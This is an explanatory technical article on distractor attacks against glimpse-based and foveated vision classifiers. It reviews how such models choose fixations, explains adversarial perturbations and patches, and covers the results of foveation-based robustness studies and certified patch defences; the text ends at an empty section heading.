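# Distractor attacks on glimpse-based and foveated vision models

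## What are glimpse-based and foveated models, and what is a distractor attack?

A glimpse-based model classifies an image from a sequence of glimpses, whereas most image classifiers process the whole image in one pass at the same resolution everywhere. Each glimpse is a small sample of the image taken around a chosen point, called the fixation. The jump from one fixation to the next is called a saccade, a term from the study of eye movements. After the last glimpse, the model combines the information it has gathered into a label. A foveated model samples an image finely near the fixation and coarsely in the periphery, roughly as the human retina does. Many models are both glimpse-based and foveated.

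A glimpse-based or foveated model has to choose where in the image to sample, and a distractor attack exploits that choice. The attacker places or creates a lure, which is image content that draws the glimpses away from the target (the object the model should recognise), so the model outputs the wrong label.

These models were first designed to reduce computation. The computation in a convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the 2010s, grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, proposed the recurrent attention model, a network whose computation depends on the number and size of its glimpses, not on the size of the image. Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, compare 24 models of this kind, including their own, and observe that the 2014 model already had every part that the later ones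 use: a module that turns a location into a glimpse, an encoder, a memory, a policy for choosing the next fixation, and an output stage.

### One pass through the recurrent attention model

One of the tasks in the 2014 paper uses a 60 by 60 pixel image with a handwritten digit somewhere on it. The model starts at a random location, which it stores as two coordinates, with (0, 0) at the centre of the image and (−1, −1) at the top left corner.

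It cuts out three square patches around that location, 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, and shrinks the larger two to 12 by 12. The smallest patch keeps its full resolution, while the largest covers most of the image but is blurred. Together they form a glimpse of 432 numbers, compared with 3,600 pixels in the image.

An encoder, which Mnih and colleagues call the glimpse network, passes the patches through one layer and the coordinates through another, and merges the results into a single vector $g_t$. The coordinates have to go in because the patches alone carry no record of where they came from. The model then updates its recurrent state, a list of 256 numbers that serves as its memory:

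$$h_t = \max\big(0,\; A\,h_{t-1} + B\,g_t + c\big)$$

Here $A$, $B$ and $c$ are learned weights. The model carries only the state from one glimpse to the next, so it loses any information about a glimpse that isn't stored in the state.

A small location network, the glimpse policy, computes a pair of coordinates from $h_t$. The model draws the next fixation at random from a Gaussian distribution centred on those coordinates, with a fixed spread, so two runs on the same image can follow different paths. The cycle repeats for a set number of glimpses (up to eight in these experiments), then a classifier computes a probability for each label from the final state.

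The same state feeds both the classifier and the glimpse policy, so altering the pixels inside a glimpse can change the predicted label, the next fixation, or both. On digits surrounded by clutter, the design made fewer errors than a convolutional network of about the same size.

### How the model learns where to go

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error and computes, for each number in the network, how much the error would change if that number rose slightly. Harvey, Teng and Wood (2019) explain in *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* that cropping out a glimpse is not differentiable, so backpropagation can't compute how the label would change if the glimpse's location shifted slightly. When a glimpse leads to a wrong answer, this method can't determine which direction to move it.

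Mnih and colleagues got round this with REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning. The model runs $M$ times, and each run earns a reward $R$ of 1 if the final label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rule then estimates the gradient of the expected reward $J$ as

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\nabla \log \pi\big(l_t^i \mid s_{1:t}^i\big)\,\big(R^i - b_t^i\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gave to the location $l_t$ it drew, $s_{1:t}$ is the history of the run so far, and $b_t$ is a baseline, a learned estimate of the reward to expect at that point. In a run that beats the baseline, every location becomes more probable; in a run that falls short, less. The formula needs only the slope of the policy's own probabilities, which exists, and never a slope through the crop. Ordinary backpropagation on the labels trains the encoder, the memory and the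 classifier. REINFORCE trains the location network alone.

All the glimpses in a run share a single right-or-wrong training signal, so the gradient estimates are noisy. When Harvey and colleagues trained the recurrent attention model on photographs of faces, it learned to start at one fixed location and then spread its later glimpses almost evenly over the image. A distractor would have little effect on such a policy, which barely responds to image content, so a model can resist distraction simply because it never learned to search.

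Later models choose where to look in other ways. Hassler and colleagues reward each fixation separately, by how much it lowers the classification error, and draw fixations from a 64 by 64 probability map. *A Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes* (2021) avoids reinforcement learning by using a fully differentiable model. Eight of the 24 models in the *FoAViS* comparison have no learned policy and pick fixations by a rule, for instance wherever the model's internal representation is most uncertain. *CanViT* (2026) goes furthest in separating how glimpses are interpreted from how they are chosen. The network is trained to interpret arbitrary sequences of glimpses, and the user adds a policy for choosing where to look. An attacker who wants to move the fixations of a rule-based model has to alter the map that the rule uses, since there is no location network to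 attack.

### Hard and soft attention

Choosing a few regions and discarding the rest is hard attention. Soft attention keeps every region and gives each a weight. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built both into one image-captioning model, which makes the difference easy to see. A convolutional network first turns the image into feature vectors $a_1, \dots, a_L$, one for each part of the image. Before writing each word, the model gives every part a score $e_i$ and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

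$$w_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_k)}$$

Soft attention passes on the weighted average $z = \sum_i w_i a_i$, while hard attention draws a single part $i$ with probability $w_i$ and passes on only $a_i$. Soft attention can be trained with backpropagation because the average changes smoothly with the scores. The random draw in hard attention doesn't change smoothly, so Xu and colleagues trained that version with a rule equivalent to REINFORCE.

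Suppose a lure cuts the target's weight from 0.6 to 0.3. The soft model still receives the target's features, at half their former strength. The hard model misses them on 70 percent of its draws and receives them at full strength on the rest. A lure can weaken the target in a soft model but cannot remove it entirely, because the exponential used to compute the weights is never zero.

The meaning of "hard" attention varies. In the captioning model, even hard attention acts after a network has processed the entire image, whereas the recurrent attention model discards pixels before any network processes them. Some models classed as hard are also differentiable. The survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2021) classes the recurrent attention model as hard and the vision transformer, which weighs patches of an image against one another, as soft. But it also classes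 the spatial transformer network as hard, although that network selects a region by smooth interpolation and so learns by ordinary backpropagation.

### Plain crops and three kinds of foveation

A plain crop is a rectangle of pixels at uniform resolution, and nothing outside it enters the model. STAM, the model in *Consistency driven Sequential Transformers Attention Model for Partially Observable Scenes* (2022), divides an image into equal, non-overlapping blocks and takes in one at each step. The recurrent attention model uses nested patches that add the surrounding area at lower resolution, but the resolution drops in steps. Three other methods reduce it gradually.

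Log-polar sampling describes each point of the image by its distance and its angle from the fixation $(x_t, y_t)$, and takes the logarithm of the distance:

$$\rho = \ln\sqrt{(x-x_t)^2+(y-y_t)^2}, \qquad \varphi = \operatorname{atan2}(y-y_t,\; x-x_t)$$

The model reads the image at points evenly spaced in $\rho$ and $\varphi$. Because $\rho$ is logarithmic, each ring of sample points is larger than the last by a constant factor, so the rings are closer together near the fixation and further apart away from it. Hassler and colleagues use 64 rings of 64 points, or 4,096 samples for an image of any size, and extend the rings far enough that a fixation at one edge still samples the opposite side. *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust against Adversarial Attacks* (Kiritani and Ono, 2020) samples only between an inner and an outer circle. When an object rotates about the fixation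 or grows, its log-polar picture only slides along one axis, but when the object moves sideways the picture changes shape, so the choice of fixation matters more than with a plain crop.

A second method keeps every pixel position and blurs the image more strongly with distance. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) uses a formula of this kind for the resolution $R$ that remains at each point:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{a}{a + e(x,y)}, \qquad e(x,y) = \frac{D(x,y)}{p}$$

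$D$ is the distance from the fixation in pixels and $p$ is the number of pixels per degree of visual angle, so $e$ is the eccentricity in degrees. Resolution is 1 at the fixation, a half where $e = a$, and a quarter where $e = 3a$. R-Blur, the method in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), follows estimates of human acuity more closely. It adds random noise to the image, makes one colour copy and one grey copy, and blurs them according to how well people perceive colour and brightness, respectively, at each distance from the fixation.

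*SideEye* (2017) calls plain radial blur "naive foveation" because human peripheral vision loses more than sharpness. The third method is meant to capture that further loss. It divides the image into pooling regions that grow in proportion to eccentricity, and replaces the pixels in each region with summary statistics of the texture there. *Efficient Dataflow Modeling of Peripheral Encoding in the Human Visual System* (2021) describes this as the state-of-the-art model of peripheral vision. Unlike blur, which removes fine detail but keeps the coarse layout, pooled statistics can preserve fine texture while losing the exact position of each piece. Researchers show this by adjusting random pixels until their statistics match those of a photograph.

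All three methods act on the image itself, but some models foveate later. Hassler and colleagues describe FoveaTer as running the complete image through a shallow convolutional network, then averaging the distant features into larger and larger blocks. In such a model, an attacker's changes to the periphery pass through several layers at full resolution before being averaged.

### What the glimpse policy has to go on

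STAM's policy chooses each location using only past glimpses, so a distractor in a corner cannot affect the policy until a glimpse includes it. The recurrent attention model also chooses locations this way, but its widest patch is so large that, on small images, this is almost no different from receiving the whole image. For example, on a 100 by 100 pixel image with four nested patches, the outermost patch is 96 pixels wide.

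Most hard-attention models first analyse the complete image, sometimes at low resolution, according to *A Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes*. In *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014) added a context network to the recurrent attention model. This network receives a shrunken copy of the whole image and sets the first fixation. On a task with pairs of digits in a noisy image, the model had a 5% error rate with the context network and 7% without it. AdaptiveNN, the model in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025), also begins with a quick glance at the scene before it fixates on any region. When a model starts with an overview, a lure anywhere in the image can influence the first fixation if it is large or bright enough to remain detectable after the image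 is shrunk.

Ba and colleagues worried that their network would predict the label directly from the overview, so they fed the overview into the upper of the memory's two layers, which chooses glimpse locations, and connected the classifier only to the lower layer. Anything in the overview can therefore change the predicted label only by changing where the glimpses go.

### Perturbations, patches and what the attacker knows

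An adversarial perturbation is a small change to many pixels, computed to cause an error. The most common limit on its size is the L-infinity budget $\epsilon$, which allows every pixel value to change by up to $\epsilon$. Kiritani and Ono set $\epsilon = 2/255$, which is two brightness levels out of 255 in each colour channel.

The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established it as the usual test. Let $L(x, y)$ be the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives the true label $y$ of image $x$ a low probability. PGD repeats one update:

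$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\Big), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same small step $\eta$. The projection $\Pi$ then keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. To obtain a particular wrong label (the attacker's class), the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss.

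PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, because a run from a single starting point might get stuck. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their experiments used ordinary networks, which, unlike models that draw their fixations at random, return the same gradient every time for the same image.

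Robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that a model still classifies correctly, always depends on the attack used to measure it, including its settings. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a PGD attack may need thousands of steps to estimate robustness accurately. Kiritani and Ono found that their attack succeeded more often when they cut the step size from 0.5/255 to 0.2/255.

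An adversarial patch, by contrast, can change one small area of the image by any amount but leaves the rest alone, as a sticker on a wall would. A patch suits a distractor attack because it can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes and need not touch the target. A perturbation can also create a lure if it draws the policy to a plain stretch of background through changes a human viewer doesn't notice.

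Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the attacker knows the model's structure and all its weights, and can compute the gradient that PGD needs. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs. SPSA, the other attack that Kiritani and Ono used, works in this setting because it estimates the gradient by making small random changes and comparing the results. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and hopes that it also fools the target. White-box attacks can be much more effective than the other two. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, kept 46% robust accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

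### Two routes to an error

An attacker can corrupt what the model takes in at the target, or can send its glimpses somewhere else. An equation that Ba and colleagues wrote down for training makes the division exact. If $l$ stands for a whole sequence of fixations, the probability that the model gives the label $y$ to image $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{l} p(l \mid x)\; p(y \mid l, x)$$

The first factor is the glimpse policy: how probable is this sequence of fixations? The second is recognition: given these fixations, how probable is this label? Differentiating with respect to the pixels, as an attacker would, gives one term for each:

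$$\nabla_x\, p(y \mid x) = \sum_l p(l \mid x)\,\nabla_x\, p(y \mid l, x) \;+\; \sum_l p(y \mid l, x)\,\nabla_x\, p(l \mid x)$$

An attack that follows only the first sum treats the fixations as fixed and disrupts recognition at those points. A distractor attack moves the fixations, which is the effect captured by the second sum. It can do this by using gradients or by pasting in a lure, which need not resemble anything in particular. If the lure holds the glimpses on empty background, the classifier has to rely on whatever fragments the periphery supplied. If it depicts an object of the attacker's class, the model may recognise that object correctly and report it as the label.

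The second sum is easy to leave out because backpropagation from the label stops at the crop. Kiritani and Ono's model has separate pathways, a "what" pathway that classifies and a "where" pathway that chooses the next fixation, and their PGD attack used only the gradient from the "what" pathway. The perturbation may have shifted some fixations, since both pathways read the same pixels, but the attack was not designed to do so. Their experiment therefore measures how well the model resists corrupted recognition. Measuring its resistance to distraction would require an adaptive attack, one designed around the particular model, that explicitly targets the "where" pathway.

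## Why might seeing less protect a model, and why might it expose one?

The argument that seeing less protects a model dates back to the recurrent attention model. In 2014, Mnih and colleagues suggested that attention-based models handle clutter well because they can "simply ignore it by not looking at it". They tested this with clutter made of 8 by 8 pixel fragments of other digits, scattered at random. On 60 by 60 images without clutter, a convolutional network misread 2.3% of the digits and the attention model about 1.9%. With four fragments in each image, the error rates rose to 7.8% for the convolutional network and 5.2% for the attention model with eight glimpses. On 100 by 100 images with eight fragments, the error rates were 16.5% and 10.8%. Clutter hurt the attention model less, but the fragments were not placed to attract its glimpses.

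An attacker can't change a model's output by altering pixels that never enter the model. Levine and Feizi (2020) built a defence on this principle in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) makes a similar case from human vision, where fixation and foveation help people discount irrelevant perturbations. In that paper, perturbations computed against the foveated model appeared more concentrated on the meaningful parts of the image than those computed against an ordinary vision transformer, which hints at how an attack adapts.

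A model that discards most of an image may be more exposed to attack because it depends heavily on keeping the right part. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) found that attacks on its recurrent attention model often drew attention away from the main object.

### What a missed target costs

Ba and colleagues' equation for $p(y \mid x)$ sums over every possible sequence of fixations. Sorting the sequences into those that land on the target and those that miss it leaves only three numbers. For a model that takes one glimpse, let $f$ be the chance that the glimpse lands on the target, $a$ the accuracy if it does, and $b$ the accuracy if it does not. Then

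$$\text{accuracy} = f\,a + (1-f)\,b$$

An attack on recognition lowers $a$, and a distractor attack lowers $f$. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Situation | $f$ | $a$ | $b$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 81% |
| Recognition corrupted | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 57.5% |
| Glimpse moved | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 40% |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 30% |
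| Glimpse moved, misses always give the attacker's class | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0 | 34% |

When the lure moves only the glimpse, the model recognises targets as well as before but loses half its accuracy. In this example, lowering $a$ by one percentage point reduces accuracy by 0.95 points, while lowering $f$ by one point reduces it by $a - b$, or 0.75 points. The lure does more damage overall only because it lowers $f$ by 55 points, while the recognition attack lowers $a$ by 25. A lure that brought $f$ down to about 63% would do the same damage as the recognition attack. Only experiments can show how far a lure moves $f$ in a real model.

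If a lure captured the glimpse every time, accuracy would fall to its floor, $b$. With a plain crop, $b$ is close to chance. A foveated model may do better, because its periphery can still include a blurred version of the target.

The formula is exact, but it is an assumption that one of its numbers can change without affecting the others. For example, a lure beside the target can enter the same glimpse and lower $a$ as well. With several glimpses, $f$ becomes the chance that at least one lands on the target, and $a$ averages over runs with different numbers of useful glimpses, such as one or six.

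$a$ also varies across the target. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) shows this with two attacked images, which are too few to establish how often it happens. FALcon, an active-vision model, classified the first image correctly when the initial fixations lay along the object's body, but wrongly when they lay on either side of a dark adversarial spot. The second image showed a goldfish, and only one of the fixations tried, near the head, led to the right label.

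*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* tested the effect of fixation on a larger scale, trying 49 fixations in an evenly spaced grid on each image and computing a separate attack for each one. Choosing the best fixation raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images, with the larger gain on clean ones. That choice requires knowing the correct label, so the result is an upper limit on what a better fixation policy could achieve.

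### Why a change outside every glimpse has no effect

Consider a model that receives only plain crops and makes no random choices. It starts every image from the same state $h_0$ and the same fixation $l_1$. At each step it reads the pixels of image $x$ inside a window $W(l_t)$, updates its state and computes the next fixation:

$$h_t = F\big(h_{t-1},\; x|_{W(l_t)},\; l_t\big), \qquad l_{t+1} = P(h_t)$$

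After $T$ glimpses, the model computes the label from $h_T$. Suppose an attacker makes a new image $x'$ by changing anything outside the windows $W(l_1), \dots, W(l_T)$ that the model used on the original.

The first fixation and the starting state don't depend on the image, so they are the same for both images. If the model arrives at step $t$ with the same state and fixation for both, it reads the same pixels from the same window, so it computes the same new state and next fixation. By induction, every step is the same for both images, and so is the label. A lure that stays outside the windows therefore has no effect, however large or bright it is, even if it is a perfect picture of the attacker's class.

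The result means that an attacker must alter at least one pixel inside a window on the original path. Once the model sees an altered pixel, its path can change and the guarantee no longer applies. For example, a few altered pixels in the second window might act as a trigger, sending the third glimpse to a lure off the original path that the model would otherwise never have reached. A white-box attacker can compute the path in advance. If the model has a fixed starting point, like the one Harvey and colleagues trained, an attacker who knew that point could place a trigger there without running the model.

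Many models, including the recurrent attention model, do make random choices, but a weaker form of the guarantee still holds for them. Run the model on both images with the same random draws. The two runs stay identical unless the run on the original image uses a window that contains a changed pixel. If that happens with probability $q$, then for every label $y$

$$\big|\,p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)\,\big| \le q$$

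If 15% of the original paths touch the altered area, the attack can lower the probability of the correct label by at most 15 percentage points. Ba and colleagues note that their trained model can also go straight to the location its policy predicts, without a random draw.

### The periphery lets lures in

The assumption that real models most often break is that the model receives only crops. On small images, the recurrent attention model's widest patch covers almost the whole image, and many other models begin with an overview. *Task-Driven Fixation Network* (2025) describes a model that first attempts its task from a low-resolution view of the whole image, then adds sharp regions as needed. *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) restricts its classifier to windows 77 pixels wide but lets its glimpse policy see the entire image.

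An overview gives the model input from the whole image at the first step, although shrinking the image can remove some lures. If the overview replaces each 8 by 8 block of pixels with its average, a white 4 by 4 square on a black background raises the average of its block by a quarter of the full brightness range, if the square falls inside one block. A fine checkerboard with the same average brightness as the background disappears from the overview. The induction therefore still works for a deterministic model with an overview, but only for edits that change neither the overview nor the original windows.

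Designers accept this exposure because the overview also helps the model find its target. If an image is divided into 49 equal windows and the target covers four of them, a model without an overview that picks six different windows at random will include at least one of those four only 42% of the time. If one hit is enough, and $a$ and $b$ keep their invented values of 0.85 and 0.10, the model's accuracy is 41%. A lure cannot influence which windows this model picks, but even without an attack the model is only about as accurate as the distracted model in the table. Random search is as likely to miss the target as it is to miss a lure of the same size.

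A policy that reads only crops can do better than random search when earlier glimpses give clues to the target's position. It can also do well when the position is predictable. Mnih and colleagues used a single 8 by 8 crop per glimpse, with no coarse view of the surroundings, to classify centred digits in 28 by 28 images. The error rate was 43% with one random glimpse and 1.3% with six glimpses.

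How much a periphery helps depends on the task. An overview helped Ba and colleagues' model read pairs of digits in a noisy image. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*, found no such benefit on small photographs, where the object is usually near the centre. They trained a hard-attention classifier with 12 sizes of sharp patch and three periphery settings. The best accuracy was 65.3% with no periphery, 63.4% with a moderate one and 59.0% with a wide one. They used the same random seed throughout the main comparison, so the two-point gap between no periphery and a moderate one could be chance.

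Removing peripheral vision might therefore protect a model for centred objects, as the induction argument describes, with little loss of accuracy. A model that has to search a large scene would probably lose much more accuracy.

### Counting votes

A model can avoid choosing where to look by using every window. For example, it might divide a 224 by 224 pixel image into 49 fixed, non-overlapping windows, each 32 pixels wide, classify each window separately, and report the class with the most votes. An attacker might then add an adversarial patch 32 pixels wide.

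Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give a formula for how many windows the patch can touch along each axis:

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

Here $p$ is the width of the patch, $r$ is the width of a window, and $s$ is the distance from one window to the next. When all three are 32, $w$ is 2, so the patch touches at most four windows.

At worst, each of those four windows switches its vote from the correct class to the strongest rival. Each switch reduces the lead by two, so four reduce it by eight, and a lead of more than eight votes is safe wherever the attacker puts the patch and whatever it shows. A result of 29 to 20 becomes 25 to 24 at worst, but 28 to 20, with one vote for a third class, could become a tie at 24.

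Levine and Feizi prove this kind of rule for windows placed at every possible position, including ones that wrap around the image's edges. The leading answer must be ahead by at least twice the number of windows the patch can touch, plus one vote if the rival would win a tie. With the same image, patch and window sizes as the 49-window example, the patch would touch 3,969 of 50,176 windows, or 7.9%, close to the 8.2% in that example. Certified patch defences use counts like these to guarantee that no patch of a given size can change the model's answer for certain images.

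Suppose the 49 fixed windows are replaced with six that a glimpse policy chooses after receiving an overview of the image, including the patch. All six locations can then depend on the patch, so it can change every vote and turn a 6 to 0 result into 0 to 6. This can happen even if none of the chosen windows contains an altered pixel. For example, the patch can cause the policy to choose an unaltered area of sky, and that glimpse's vote will be based on sky.

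A vote among only six windows can still protect a model if the windows are fixed and further apart than the width of the patch. The patch could then touch only one window, so a result of 5 to 1 would become 4 to 2 at worst. If the six fixed windows were packed together in two rows of three, a patch could touch four of them, enough to turn 6 to 0 into 2 to 4.

A deterministic policy that receives only crops falls between these cases. By the induction argument, nothing changes until the first glimpse that contains part of the patch. If the patch first appears in the fifth of six glimpses, only the last two votes can change, so a 6 to 0 result is still safe. If it appears in the first glimpse, all six votes can change.

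The vote-counting argument also works only if the windows overlap little relative to the size of the image. In the layout that Elsayed and colleagues used, the 77-pixel windows start eight pixels apart, giving 361 possible locations on a 224-pixel image. By the PatchGuard formula, a 32-pixel patch can touch 14 windows along each axis, or 196 in total. Changing those windows' votes could reduce the leading class's margin by 392, more than the 361-vote margin it would have even if every window voted for it.

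Models often average scores instead of counting votes, which removes the limit on how much one window can contribute. If 45 untouched windows each favour the correct class by 2 points, four altered windows that each favour a rival by 25 points will outweigh them by 100 to 90. Xiang and colleagues found that patches create extremely large scores like these. They tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that averages features from across the image. Each feature can draw on an area 483 pixels wide, so a small patch can affect most features. On a ten-class set of photographs, a patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of wrong local predictions from 15.3% to 56.4%, and the final answer was wrong on 99.1% of the images.

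According to Hassler and colleagues, if a model simply pools its glimpses, earlier ones cannot affect how it adds later ones. In a recurrent model, however, a single altered glimpse changes the state carried forward, so it can affect the rest of the run even if no later fixation moves.

The count applies only to changes confined to a small area. An adversarial perturbation spread across the image can reach all 49 windows, so no lead is large enough to guarantee the answer.

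## Does a blurred or coarse periphery make a model harder to fool?

Foveation might protect recognition even when an attacker cannot move the fixations. To test this effect alone, researchers use models with no glimpse policy and either set the fixations in advance or take them from a separate network. In these experiments, foveated models resist small perturbations better than ordinary networks do, but have little or no advantage against large ones. Noise added during training accounts for much of the best result.

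### Cropping the image after the attack

Luo, Boix and colleagues made an early case for foveation as a defence in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015). They foveate an image simply by cropping it and resizing the crop to fit the network's input.

Their hypothesis is that a crop should preserve the object but disrupt the perturbation. Training photographs show objects at many positions and sizes, so a network learns to recognise an object that has been shifted or enlarged. Nothing in training teaches it to respond consistently to a perturbation changed in the same way.

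Near an image that the network recognises, its score $f$ for the correct class changes almost linearly with the pixels. If $T$ is the crop, $\delta$ the perturbation and $w$ the weights that describe this local behaviour, then

$$f\big(T(x+\delta)\big) \approx w\cdot T(x) + w\cdot T(\delta)$$

The attacker chooses $\delta$ to make $w\cdot\delta$ strongly negative. If the hypothesis is right, the crop leaves the clean image's contribution to the score about as high as before, while $w\cdot\delta$ moves toward zero because the shifted pattern no longer lines up with the weights.

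Luo and colleagues tried this on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's top five predictions. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that caused an error, using either the L-BFGS optimisation method or the sign of the gradient. They then cropped the attacked image to the box a human annotator had drawn around the object.

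The L-BFGS perturbations cut AlexNet's accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%, and the crop restored it to 78.0%. GoogLeNet recovered to 83.1% and VGG to 82.6%, each within about four points of its accuracy without an attack. The crop was less effective against sign perturbations, leaving the three networks at 69% to 73%.

The recovery was nearly complete in large part because the attack used the smallest perturbation that causes an error, which a slight disturbance can undo. When Luo and colleagues gave every image an L-BFGS perturbation of the same size, an average change of 5.3 per pixel, the crop raised AlexNet's accuracy from 11.7% to 54.0%, still 24 points below its accuracy without an attack. Removing clutter explains only a small part of this gain, because the same crop added just two to six points on unattacked images.

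Another of their experiments weakens the simplest argument for a coarse periphery. The part of each perturbation that lay on the object did almost as much damage by itself as the whole perturbation. The part on the background did far less, leaving accuracy about 40 points higher. If the model is fixating on the object, most of the damaging pixels are in the sharp region, so blurring the periphery can't remove them.

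The main weakness of the study is that the attacker never prepared for the final crop. Luo and colleagues did compute one set of perturbations directly on the cropped object, which cut AlexNet's accuracy from 81.9% to 1.8%. They then shifted the crop slightly, and accuracy rose to 76.8%. The defence works as long as the defender chooses the crop after the attacker has computed the perturbations. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* calls the reported gains suspect for this reason.

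The same problem affects a version in which a saliency model (a network that predicts where people would look), rather than a human annotator, picked three regions to crop. AlexNet recovered to 70.8% with these crops. Luo and colleagues noticed that the saliency maps barely changed under attack, and attributed this to having computed the perturbations to cause misclassification, not to alter the maps.

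### Perturbations that survive the crop

An attacker who can't predict the exact crop can prepare for the whole range of likely ones. Instead of raising the loss for one view of the image, the attacker raises the average loss over random transformations $T$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(T(x+\delta),\,y)\big]$$

In practice, the attacker draws several transformations at each step of PGD and averages their gradients. This method, called expectation over transformation, comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018). *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) cites that work as evidence that an adversarial example can keep fooling a model in the physical world as the viewpoint and lighting change. A perturbation can therefore still work after being moved and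 rescaled if the attacker optimizes it for those changes.

The linear approximation gives a rough estimate of how much an unpredictable crop hinders the attacker. Suppose the defender picks one of $K$ crops at random, and the pixel patterns that harm each crop are completely unrelated. A sign perturbation computed from the average gradient then does about $1/\sqrt{K}$ as much damage to each crop as one computed for that crop alone. With ten crops, the attacker needs about 3.2 times the perturbation budget to do the same damage to all of them. If the patterns partly agree, the attacker needs a smaller increase. By this estimate, an unpredictable crop makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

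### Retinal and cortical sampling

Reddy and colleagues avoided the flaw in the 2015 experiments by passing the attack's gradient through the foveation. They built two foveated models on ResNet. The retinal model samples the image densely near the fixation and sparsely further away. The cortical model takes four nested crops, 40 to 240 pixels wide, resizes each to 40 by 40 and processes each in its own branch of the network. This arrangement resembles the nested patches of the recurrent attention model.

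Both models average their class scores over five preset fixations. One of the two baselines does the same with an ordinary ResNet applied to five plain crops, so averaging alone can't explain an advantage over that baseline. The other baseline applies a single ResNet to the whole image.

Most of the attacks used five-step PGD. For budgets up to 0.02 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 (about five brightness levels out of 255), the foveated models beat the better baseline by 0 to 30 points, depending on the attack and the dataset. With larger budgets, the advantage disappeared. In a test on ten ImageNet classes, the retinal model kept the correct class among its top three for 84% of images at a budget of 0.005, 60% at 0.01, 24% at 0.02 and 1.4% at 0.05. On CIFAR10, both foveated models fell to about 0% at 0.05, while a network trained on attacked images kept 31%.

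Retinal sampling did not reduce accuracy on clean ImageNet images. The retinal model scored 62.9%, compared with 61.3% for the five plain crops, while the cortical model scored only 56.3%.

Reddy and colleagues also tested an attack that ignores the foveation. Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet with a budget of 0.005 left the retinal model with 93% accuracy, but those computed through the retinal model left it with 56%. The figures for the cortical model were 89% and 55%. The two attacks used slightly different sets of images, but the gaps suggest how much testing with an attack like the one in 2015 can overstate a foveated model's robustness.

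To find the source of the gain, they removed parts of each mechanism. Shrinking crops evenly and then enlarging them again made the network less robust than the best baseline, and blurring the crops evenly helped only slightly. They concluded that uneven sampling matters most, and speculated that it steers training towards larger-scale features, which small perturbations affect less. The gain held when they raised the PGD steps from 5 to 20. In the conference version, *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, the same team (Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, now listed with the first author's full surname) ran some attacks for up to 1,000 steps.

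### Foveated texture helps with scenes but not clearly with objects

Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module*, tested a different form of foveation, which replaces the periphery with pooled texture. They added a texture module to a VGG network, trained ten randomly initialised networks on a 20-class set of scenes and a 20-class set of objects, then attacked them with PGD.

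The module significantly improved robust accuracy for scenes, but the increase for objects was not statistically significant. The difference may be because texture often identifies a scene, such as a forest or a beach, while an object's label depends more on how its parts fit together, but the result alone can't confirm that. With ten networks, a small benefit for objects could also have gone undetected.

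An earlier version of *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* cites 40% accuracy for the texture module under five-step PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.005, and compares it with nearly 50% for its own method under a stronger attack. The comparison is loose because the two teams trained different networks on different images.

### R-Blur

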